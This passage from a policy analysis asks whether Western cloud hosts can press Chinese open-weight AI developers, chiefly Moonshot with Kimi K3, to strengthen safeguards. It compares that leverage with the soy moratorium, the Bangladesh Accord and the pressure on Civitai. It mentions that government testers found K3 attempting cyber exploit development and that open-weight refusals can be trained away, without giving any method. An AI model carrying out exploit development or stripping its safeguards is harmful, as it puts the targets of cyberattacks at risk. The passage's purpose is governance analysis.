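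If all the large hosts delisted K3 together, *h* could fall to zero. In that case, if the same $10 million moved to the API, Moonshot would lose $20 million. Under R1's licence *r* is zero, so the developer would lose no revenue from a delisting and would gain some if any customers moved to its API.

Customers could easily switch hosts. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison (2026) found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, most at $3 per million input tokens. If a customer moved to a host too small to need an agreement, Moonshot would lose its share, but the customer would still have K3.

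Moonshot would find it harder to serve all those customers itself. According to Interconnected, it had to pause new sign-ups during the rush after K3's launch, so it depends on hosts for computing power as well as sales. American chip controls could increase that dependence. Amazon therefore has more bargaining power than it would from the revenue share alone.

### Overseas revenue at other developers

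MiniMax earns much of its money abroad, but not mainly from Western hosts. It reported in the prospectus for its January 2026 Hong Kong listing that more than 70% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from outside mainland China. Most of its total revenue came from consumer products such as Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters, and Hailuo, which makes videos. Apple and Google, whose app stores carry Talkie, probably had more power over MiniMax's income at that point than any company hosting its open weights.

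Zhipu, by contrast, reported in its prospectus that about 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 came from installing models on customers' computers, and that most of those customers were in China. If a Western host had dropped GLM then, it would have had little effect on Zhipu's revenue. Both companies' figures predate their strongest models, so the proportions may have changed a good deal since.

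Alibaba has a large cloud business of its own. Earlier in 2026 it sold the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, probably for commercial reasons (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). With Qwen 3.8 it went back to publishing the weights of its top model and followed Moonshot in asking outside hosts for a share of revenue. If these terms become normal, more developers could lose revenue when a host drops a model. In late 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues were uncertain whether such business strategies would be viable in the long term.

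### What developers gain besides fees

Developers also gain customers and credibility from Western distribution. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company opened the weights of later ones. Few Americans had heard of Moonshot until programmers found its models cheap and effective. In July, the New York Times covered the K3 launch on its front page.

Zhipu's main model was closed in 2024, but DeepSeek's success with R1 persuaded the company's leaders to publish weights too. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that a Chinese company had to publish its weights to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API", according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

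This is good evidence that Western attitudes can influence a Chinese developer. But they pushed Zhipu towards releasing its weights, which made its models harder to control. American customers were worried about their data, so Zhipu let them run the model themselves. Releasing the weights also helped anyone who wanted to remove the model's safeguards.

A place in a big host's catalogue adds to a model's reputation. AWS called the Chinese models it added in February 2026 "the most capable open weights models available today". A cautious buyer at an insurance company may trust that more than a benchmark score published in Beijing. The effect is hard to measure, because Chinese open models were already popular before AWS listed them. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) reports that their share of traffic on OpenRouter, which is only one marketplace, rose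 from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later.

Reputation probably matters most to a company that is about to sell shares. Moonshot raised more than $2 billion in May and has been preparing for a possible listing, according to Outlook Business' *China’s Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants*. TechNode noted that it reportedly raised another $3.5 billion in July at a valuation of $35 billion. If AWS dropped K3 over its safety record shortly before a listing, Moonshot's valuation could fall by far more than the fees it lost.

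Bad publicity does not always hurt, though. DeepSeek's downloads rose sharply while European regulators were investigating it. Reading that a regulator dislikes a free app may make users curious, but investors are more likely to worry about sales when they read that Amazon has dropped a product.

### Whether hosts ask for better safeguards

A host could use its leverage by asking a developer for jailbreak results before listing a model. Microsoft listed R1 without any safety results from DeepSeek.

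Amazon also added K3 to Bedrock despite its poor results on a government test. By mid-August, American and British government testers had found that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber operations", in a passage that Webster quotes. Amazon listed K3 about a month later. The company may have asked Moonshot for improvements or planned its own filters.

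K3's licence contains almost nothing about safety. Users must obey the law, and Moonshot offers the model without warranty. Moonshot could have required its certified partners to filter dangerous requests, just as it requires large hosts to negotiate. Reports of its agreement with Amazon mention payments but no safety conditions, although the contract is private.

Databricks, an American data company that hosts Moonshot's Kimi models, places its conditions on customers. It can suspend customers it reasonably suspects of breaking its terms, and it forbids them to remove Moonshot's notices from the models or their documentation. It also warns that the models may produce inaccurate or offensive output. These terms protect Databricks and Moonshot, and they would not prevent a separate demand that Moonshot make the next Kimi model safer.

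Developers get little information about misuse from the largest hosts. AWS's policy is not to share prompts and answers with model providers. This protects customers, but it also means that if someone finds a new jailbreak for K3 on Bedrock, Moonshot won't learn about it from Amazon's records.

Amazon could solve this problem without compromising anyone's privacy by running its own attacks on a model and sending the developer the prompts that worked, with a deadline for improvement. A developer that wanted to stay in the catalogue would then know what to fix.

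The House committees may hold the best evidence of whether anyone has tried to negotiate over safeguards with a Chinese developer. Jones reported that in April they asked Airbnb and Anysphere for their communications with Chinese model providers. Airbnb had little reason to negotiate with a developer it did not pay, but Anysphere had a commercial connection to Moonshot and was a much more important customer.

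### Changes that developers have made

Several developers have changed their conduct since R1 came out, and most of the changes have a fairly clear cause.

| Change | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek appointed an EU representative in 2025 | Action by the Greek data protection authority |
| DeepSeek let South Korean users keep their data out of training | Action by the South Korean privacy regulator |
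| Zhipu published the weights of its main models | DeepSeek's success, and American distrust of Chinese APIs |
| Moonshot made large hosts negotiate over K3 | The cost of training, and plans to sell shares |
| Alibaba again published the weights of its strongest Qwen model | Commercial strategy |
| Moonshot dropped a deal for access to Nvidia chips | A new American export rule |

A clear upstream effect on safety would require a host to refuse to list a model until its safeguards improved, and the developer to then improve them. None of these changes happened that way. A private request could have had some effect that outsiders can't see, particularly now that hosts and developers negotiate contracts.

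After Perplexity and Microsoft retrained R1, DeepSeek released its own update in May 2025, which gave more stock answers to political questions than the original. Western companies had shown that they could remove much of the problem themselves, which may have given DeepSeek even less reason to do so.

Moonshot's cancelled chip deal shows how fast a Chinese developer can react when it needs something from outside China. In November 2026 the US government announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely. That week Moonshot abandoned a $150 million plan to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. American developers were also trying to stop Chinese rivals from collecting American models' answers for training. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms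 Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the chip restrictions and these efforts together as a serious threat to the Chinese developers.

Companies and countries that supply chips can put more pressure on a developer than those that distribute its finished models, because a model that is already public does not depend on its distributors. The House chairmen apparently also saw that suppliers have more influence. According to IANS, they called for scrutiny of American firms that sell labelled training data to Chinese laboratories. But losing chips gives Moonshot no reason to add safeguards to K3, and a company short of computing power may spend less of it on safety training.

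### Costs that safer conduct would not avoid

Even a large loss would give Moonshot little incentive to make its models safer if it would incur that loss regardless of how safe they were. The proposed ban on Chinese models in federal contract work would apply to all Chinese developers, so one that spent heavily on safety would still lose those customers.

The chairmen may even worry more about dependence as the models improve. If Alibaba made Qwen as hard to jailbreak as the best American models, more banks and hospitals would want to use it.

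Washington's threats against Moonshot concern how the company trains its models and obtains chips. In July, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused it of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Bessent was considering sanctions on Moonshot, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from copying another model's answers. The company might avoid sanctions by changing how it trains its models, but not by making K3 refuse to write malware.

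Moonshot's new contracts make such threats more credible. A host that only downloads public weights can argue that US law protects the import of information. But a contract with Moonshot is plainly a business transaction, which Treasury sanctions or a Commerce Department order could cover. Interconnected makes the same point, that revenue brings exposure to regulation.

A developer could respond by going back to a licence like R1's. It would lose the hosts' payments, but hosts would no longer need a contract with the developer, and Washington would have a weaker case against them. Sanctions on revenue-sharing deals could therefore push developers towards the kind of release that Western firms can influence least.

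Pressure can improve safety only if the developer benefits from making its models safer. Hosts could, for example, promise a prominent place in their catalogues to any open model, from any country, that met a published standard for resisting jailbreaks. Zhipu could work towards that standard. Such a promise would require little of Amazon and would be more useful than general warnings about Chinese AI.

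Such a standard would work better for misuse than for censorship. Moonshot can add refusals for cyberattacks without offending Beijing. But if, to please Amazon, it published a model without censorship on Tiananmen Square, it could get into serious trouble at home, and no revenue share would be worth that. Better refusals would still have limited value in an open-weight model because others can train them away, so they would mainly protect people who use the original version through a host.

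### Beijing's influence on what developers release

The Chinese government has far more power over these developers than any Western host does. It can stop Moonshot from publishing the next Kimi, while Amazon can only remove K3 from one catalogue.

In mid-2026 China's Ministry of Commerce led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The discussions covered open and closed models, including some unreleased ones. Officials also talked about treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. It was unclear whether or when any limits would take effect.

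Chinese legal scholars have proposed a more detailed system. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers would register basic open-source technology with the authorities, more advanced technology would go through a security assessment and export controls, and the most sensitive would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the release of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Cheung and Wang found growing support for a tiered system but no legislation.

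Huang's list is close to what Western safety researchers want. If Beijing adopted the list, that would probably do more to keep dangerous weights off Hugging Face than years of letters to Airbnb. It would not reduce censorship, and the government could use the same system to demand more.

Beijing also has reasons to want the releases to continue. China is short of computing power, and open weights let developers around the world improve and run Chinese models on their own machines. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to published models. Banks, government offices and the army can run the models offline without depending on a foreign company. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models adds little danger for China, because few people have enough computers to run them and the United States already has stronger ones.

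Webster expects officials to restrict releases only when security risks that they cannot reduce in other ways outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. He argues that a cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model might change their minds, partly because it would damage China's reputation. He wrote this six weeks before the South Korean bank breaches came to light. The breaches involved a DeepSeek model but were probably much too small to be the kind of disaster he had in mind.

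Western critics may find it hard to tell which government or company caused a Chinese developer's next change. If Zhipu keeps the weights of its next model private, it might be obeying Beijing, protecting its API income or reacting to trouble with American hosts. A committee chairman in Washington who wanted to claim credit would need more evidence than the timing, such as a host's written request and a matching change in the model.

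### Pressure on the most responsive firms

Pressure on distributors tends to fall on the firms most likely to cooperate. Airbnb and DoorDash cooperated with the House committees, which then used them in their report as examples of an alarming trend. Another company might well decide to keep less detailed records or describe its models more vaguely.

Hosts that screen use more strictly could also lose customers to those that don't. If Microsoft blocked a customer's security research because a filter misclassified it as an attack, the customer could rent K3 from a smaller company at the same price and with fewer checks. It could also go directly to Moonshot, which would then keep all the revenue and see the prompts. Pressure on Microsoft would then have helped Moonshot and worsened the data problem that prompted the original complaint.

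These are good reasons to choose the demands carefully, but Microsoft and Amazon are still responsible for what they sell. Even if Moonshot received the full 30% it asked for, the host would keep 70% of the revenue from K3. A firm that makes money from a model should answer for how it serves that model, regardless of what other hosts do. That includes whether it tests the model, turns on suitable filters and tells customers about known weaknesses.

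That duty would still exist if the developer never changed anything. Amazon can reasonably say that it did not train K3 and can't recall the weights, but it did choose Bedrock's default settings.

Critics can reduce the unfairness by asking every host of a model for the same things. Moonshot's licence should help them, because it refers to certified partners and requires nearly every large host to have an agreement. A regulator could ask Moonshot's American partners for a list of the models they sell, their test results and their default filters, and publish the answers side by side. Microsoft would then have less reason to fear losing customers to a rival that stayed quiet. Hosts with less than $20 million in revenue would need separate attention, since they can offer K3 without an agreement.

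## Cases where buyers and intermediaries were pressed in a producer's place

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the American legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they did not commit but could have prevented. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire people without the right to work. Such people are gatekeepers because they can stop a wrong by refusing to cooperate. For example, a company that wants to use false accounts to sell shares needs an accountant to approve the accounts, and the accountant can refuse.

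Kraakman set four conditions for this approach to work. The misconduct must be serious, and practical penalties on the wrongdoer must have failed to deter it, perhaps because the wrongdoer is abroad or has no money. The gatekeeper must have too little reason of its own to step in, since otherwise a new law would add little. The gatekeeper must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for a more cooperative one. And the law must be able to make gatekeepers detect misconduct at a reasonable cost, taking into account the burden of extra checks on honest customers.

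Western hosts of Chinese models meet some of these conditions. Penalties rarely reach DeepSeek, and Amazon's own incentives have not led it to filter DeepSeek's models by default. But a host can't reliably stop a determined user, who can run the same weights elsewhere. Kraakman also noted that gatekeeper liability supplements other enforcement in most settings, so even his theory offers little support for dropping pressure on the wrongdoer.

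He was writing about legal liability, but campaigners and companies have used boycotts, contracts and the threat of lost income in much the same way. Researchers have studied some of the results.

### Soy traders and the Amazon

In May 2006 Greenpeace linked three American grain traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the loss of millions of hectares of Amazon forest and called on them to leave the region. The traders and the food companies that bought from them faced damaging publicity and possible boycotts. By July, two trade associations whose members bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy had agreed not to buy any grown on newly cleared land. The moratorium was initially for two years, and in 2016 they extended it indefinitely. The final version covered land cleared after July 2008.

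The traders' moratorium was stricter than Brazilian law. A farmer in the Amazon must preserve 80% of a property but may clear the rest, according to *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (Sá Pessoa, 2026). Under the moratorium, most traders would not buy soy from any of that legally cleared land.

A working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies enforced the rule. Each year it mapped the soy fields in the main growing areas and compared them with the government's satellite records of deforestation. It then used a public register of rural properties to identify the farms responsible, and traders had to check their suppliers against the resulting list. A grower who cleared forest for soy therefore risked losing most buyers for the first harvest and every later one.

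#### How much forest the moratorium saved

The Brazilian government was also tightening enforcement and creating reserves at the time, so a simple comparison of deforestation before and after 2006 would credit the traders with too much. Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, dealt with this by comparing land suitable for soy with other land, both in the Amazon and in the neighbouring Cerrado savannah, where the moratorium did not apply. If each term below is the change in the annual deforestation rate after 2006, the effect of the moratorium is roughly:

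(Amazon soy land − other Amazon land) − (Cerrado soy land − other Cerrado land)

The first bracket removes the effect of policies that protected the whole Amazon. The second removes changes that affected soy land in both regions, such as a fall in crop prices.

The deforestation rate on the Amazon's soy land fell by 0.98 percentage points more than on other land there. In the Cerrado, where the moratorium did not apply, the same gap was 0.42 points, so something besides the moratorium was also helping. In the study's full model, which also controls for other differences, the moratorium accounts for 0.66 points. Deforestation on the land at risk was therefore about 35% lower than it would otherwise have been, which saved about 18,000 square kilometres of forest in ten years, though the true figure could plausibly be as low as 9,000 or as high as 27,000.

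Even on soy land, the moratorium accounted for only about a quarter of the fall in deforestation. Its effect also depended heavily on public institutions. Heilmayr and colleagues found no significant effect where the working group did not monitor farms and the owners had not registered their land. Registration without the moratorium had no measurable effect either. Where the traders' threat, monitoring and registration all applied, the deforestation rate fell by about 1.5 percentage points.

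#### Leakage

If traders refuse soy from one area, growers may clear forest elsewhere, which researchers call leakage. Heilmayr and colleagues found no sign of it nearby but could not rule it out further away. Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, looked for it with an economic model of world agriculture.

In a simulation of 2011 to 2016, the soy moratorium prevented about 4,090 square kilometres of clearing, but extra clearing elsewhere in Brazil cancelled 53% of that. Extra clearing abroad cancelled only about 3%, because American farmers made up for the lost soy mostly on land they already farmed. The net reduction in clearing worldwide was about 1,800 square kilometres.

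Leakage within Brazil was high because only 10% of the country's forest lay in municipalities where the committed traders handled at least three-quarters of the soy. If every company exporting soy to the EU had followed the same rule, the net saving would have more than doubled. These results come from a model and depend on its assumptions about how farmers respond to prices, but they suggest that pressure on buyers can do a lot of good even when half of the harm moves elsewhere.

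Some soy also escaped the rule. In 2018, growers had soy planted on 882 square kilometres of land cleared after the cutoff, according to *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains*. Much of the problem was indirect sourcing, in which a trader buys from a middleman without checking which farm grew the crop.

#### The growers' study

Aprosoja, the association of Brazilian soy growers, told the country's Supreme Court that the soy moratorium had not reduced deforestation. It relied on a study by the economist Cristiano Oliveira and the lawyer Eduardo Gaban, who found an effect "statistically indistinguishable from zero" (Barros, 2026, *estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF*). Oliveira and Gaban credited government policy with the 83.5% fall in Amazon deforestation between 2004 and 2012.

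Oliveira and Gaban measured deforestation from all causes, though they estimated that only 2.4% of it came directly from soy. They argued that the total is the proper test of whether the forest was protected. This is a reasonable point about leakage, but such a broad measure makes an effect on soy land very hard to detect. They also left out the municipalities with the worst deforestation because they could not separate the moratorium's effect there from that of the government's crackdown. Raoni Rajão, a professor and former environment ministry official, objected that this removed the places that mattered most.

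Both sides have an interest in the answer. Oliveira had written an opinion for Brazil's main farming lobby, which paid some of his travel costs, although he and Gaban both say they worked independently and without pay. WWF's Swiss branch funded *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026), and WWF's Brazilian branch was a member of the working group. The earlier study by Heilmayr and colleagues is more convincing than the growers' study because it isolates the land where the moratorium should have had an effect. Heilmayr and colleagues also agree with the growers that other causes, including government policy, accounted for most of the fall in deforestation.

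#### Why the traders left

The moratorium worked because the traders acted together, and their opponents used this against them. Brazil's competition authority investigated whether they were a cartel (Chandrasekhar 2026, *Sustainable soy*) and suspended the agreement in September 2025. Mato Grosso and other soy-growing states also passed laws to withdraw tax benefits from companies whose environmental standards were stricter than the law required. ADM, Bunge and Cargill left the agreement because they feared losing state incentives worth billions, according to Barros, and most of the other traders had left by early 2026.

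On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the state laws and declared the moratorium constitutional. Folhapress' *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja* (2026) reports that the court ended all the related cases, including the cartel investigation. Traders may therefore agree on such a rule, but states may impose financial costs on them for doing so. The traders' association welcomed the decision but referred to the moratorium in the past tense, and the growers of Mato Grosso promised to fight any replacement.

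Rausch and colleagues expect the end of the moratorium to cause about 14,000 square kilometres of additional deforestation over ten years, give or take 6,700. They want a replacement with one set of rules for the whole industry. They warn that if each trader makes its own promise, growers whose land meets the strict standards will sell to the strict traders and everyone else will sell to the rest.

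Rachael Garrett, who worked on the leakage study, says more broadly that pressure through supply chains "should not be a substitute for state-led forest policies" (University of Cambridge, *'Deforestation-free' supply chain pledges have barely impacted forest clearance in the Amazon*, 2022). Governments can regulate every crop and landowner, while a soy trader has no direct control over a cattle rancher.

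### Clothing brands and factories in Bangladesh

The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013 and killed 1,138 garment workers. The public learned which Western brands had bought clothes from the factories inside, and the brands came under pressure to make their suppliers safer. Within weeks, some began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, a legally binding agreement with trade unions.

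More than 150 brands and retailers eventually joined, according to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*. They agreed to independent inspections of 1,800 factories for fire, electrical and structural dangers, and the inspectors published their findings with photographs. The brands also had to pay their suppliers enough to cover the repairs, and workers kept their wages while a factory closed for the work. This was a much larger commitment than that of the soy traders, who only had to stop buying.

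Factories had good reason to cooperate. *Negotiating the ethical terrain in global value chains* explains that suppliers in Bangladesh typically take a series of separate orders from the same buyers. A brand can therefore end the relationship by not ordering again.

*The Current Health and Wellbeing of the Survivors of the Rana Plaza* reports that inspectors identified 80,000 hazards, an average of more than 40 per factory on the original list, and that 32 factories closed as unsafe. When the Accord's original term ended in 2018, factories had, by its own count, fixed more than four-fifths of the hazards from the first inspections.

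These figures are weaker evidence than the soy estimates. They count repairs rather than injuries or deaths, and they include no comparison with similar factories outside the Accord, some of which may have improved anyway after such a disaster. Still, a new fire door protects everyone in the building, including workers sewing for brands that never signed.

Walmart and Gap were among the companies that declined to sign the Accord, and they chose voluntary programmes instead. Bangladesh has about 5,000 garment factories by a more recent count, so the Accord's list covered just over a third of them.

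The reforms were also narrow. *Exploring the system capacity to meet occupational health and safety needs* (Akhter, Rutherford and Chu, 2019) found that the Bangladeshi government concentrated on the structural safety of buildings and largely ignored other threats to workers' health. The Accord's inspections had a similar emphasis. Pressure after a building collapse made buildings safer, but there is no reason to expect that it fixed problems nobody had pressed the brands about.

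Researchers who interviewed survivors of Rana Plaza feared that conditions would worsen once the brands' commitment ended. In 2020 a local council of manufacturers, brands and unions took over the inspections, which continued after the original agreement ended.

### Payment companies and Civitai

Civitai is a site where people share AI models, many of which generate images in a particular style or of a particular person. Some users made sexual images of real people without their consent. In 2025, payment companies that Civitai relied on to charge its customers pressed it to change its rules.

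Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai first banned content involving incest, self-harm and some fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped creators from earning money from it. It still lost its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that from 23 May, users could no longer pay by card for new memberships or for the site's currency, which they spent on generating images.

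On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. In *Policy Update* (2025), it told users that specialist payment companies required the removal before they would continue talks, and that it had to finish the removal within the week. New laws in the United States and Europe also played a part, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, but the deadline suggests that the payment companies decided the timing.

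The ban was broad enough to cover a model that produced fully clothed portraits of a politician, as well as the models that people used for abuse. Payment companies had no obvious reason to care about the difference, and a site that was running out of ways to take payments had no leverage to object. Apple and Google, by contrast, had been able to decline when Berlin's data protection commissioner asked them to remove DeepSeek's app.

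Many creators moved their models to Tensor.Art, a similar site, but in July it also restricted pornographic models and those depicting celebrities. Tensor.Art blamed pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, also from 404 Media, found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

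Nobody has measured the effect on abuse as carefully as researchers measured deforestation. The 5,000 models show that the ban did not destroy the files, but they don't show how many people kept using them. Someone who had relied on Civitai's image generator had to find another service or learn to run the model at home, and some probably gave up. Creators were also running out of easy places to publish. The payment companies therefore seem to have made abuse less convenient, which may have prevented some of it.

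### How AI hosting compares

| | Amazon soy | Bangladeshi clothing | Models on Civitai | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the producer need the intermediary's money? | Yes; the traders bought about 90% of the crop | Yes; factories depend on repeat orders | Some creators earned money there; others had no need to | Not for R1; partly for Kimi K3, because large hosts pay Moonshot |
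| Can people copy the product free? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can outsiders inspect compliance? | Yes, with satellites and a property register, though less well for indirect purchases | Yes, by visiting the factory | Yes on the site, but not for private copies | A customer can test a host's filters; nobody can see private copies |
| Do the buyers or intermediaries act together? | Yes, until 2026 | Over 150 brands did; Walmart and Gap did not | Payment companies pressed at least two sites | No; each host sets its own rules |
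| Are there other outlets? | Traders outside the agreement | Brands outside the Accord | Hugging Face, other sites and private copies | Other hosts, the developer's own service and private copies |

A soy grower who loses the main traders has few other buyers for the crop, and a factory that loses its Western brands may have to close. The soy and clothing campaigns worked mainly because producers depended on these buyers for income. DeepSeek loses no income when a host drops R1, so pressure on hosts lacks that leverage. Civitai is a much closer comparison, and its experience suggests that removing a model makes it harder to find but leaves plenty of copies.

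Kimi K3 is a partial exception, because its licence payments give Amazon a little of the power over Moonshot that Cargill had over a soy grower. The soy case suggests that a shared rule among hosts would be worth negotiating. Hosts that agreed on one privately might be accused of being a cartel, as the soy traders were. That risk would be lower if a government set the rule, as Remler proposes for testing Chinese models.

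Hosts might meet less political resistance than the traders did. Soy growers are powerful in Mato Grosso and persuaded its legislators to punish the traders that had shut them out. Moonshot has no voters in California, but it has customers there, and start-ups that rely on cheap Chinese models could lobby against a rule that cut off their access.

The soy and clothing cases also suggest that inspection matters as much as the threat. The soy traders' promise had no measurable effect where nobody was checking farms. A regulator can check a host's filters cheaply by renting the model and sending it test prompts, but it has nothing like satellite monitoring to find out what people do with a downloaded copy.

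#### Where the comparison breaks down

Success with soy did not carry over to other farm products, so it would be rash to predict the behaviour of AI companies from it. Meat-packers in the Brazilian Amazon began monitoring the ranches that supplied them directly, and those ranches cleared less forest. But ranchers widely sold cattle from offending farms through compliant ones, and the meat-packers' promises had little effect on deforestation overall, according to *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains*. In Indonesia, companies largely kept their promises about palm oil, but *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector* found no evidence that the promises had reduced deforestation beyond what would have happened anyway.

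The cases also differ in when the harm happens. Soy growers destroy forest and unsafe factories endanger garment workers during production, so a buyer can reduce the harm by changing how the producer works. Much of the harm from AI models happens after release, when someone uses the model to attack a bank or deceive people. A host also has to wait for the developer's next release to get another chance to refuse, whereas a soy trader gets one with every harvest.

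Civitai is also an imperfect guide, because many of its models are small files that work with an image generator on a good home computer. Many people who could easily keep using a banned Civitai model would find Kimi K3 too difficult or expensive to run themselves if the large hosts all dropped it at once.
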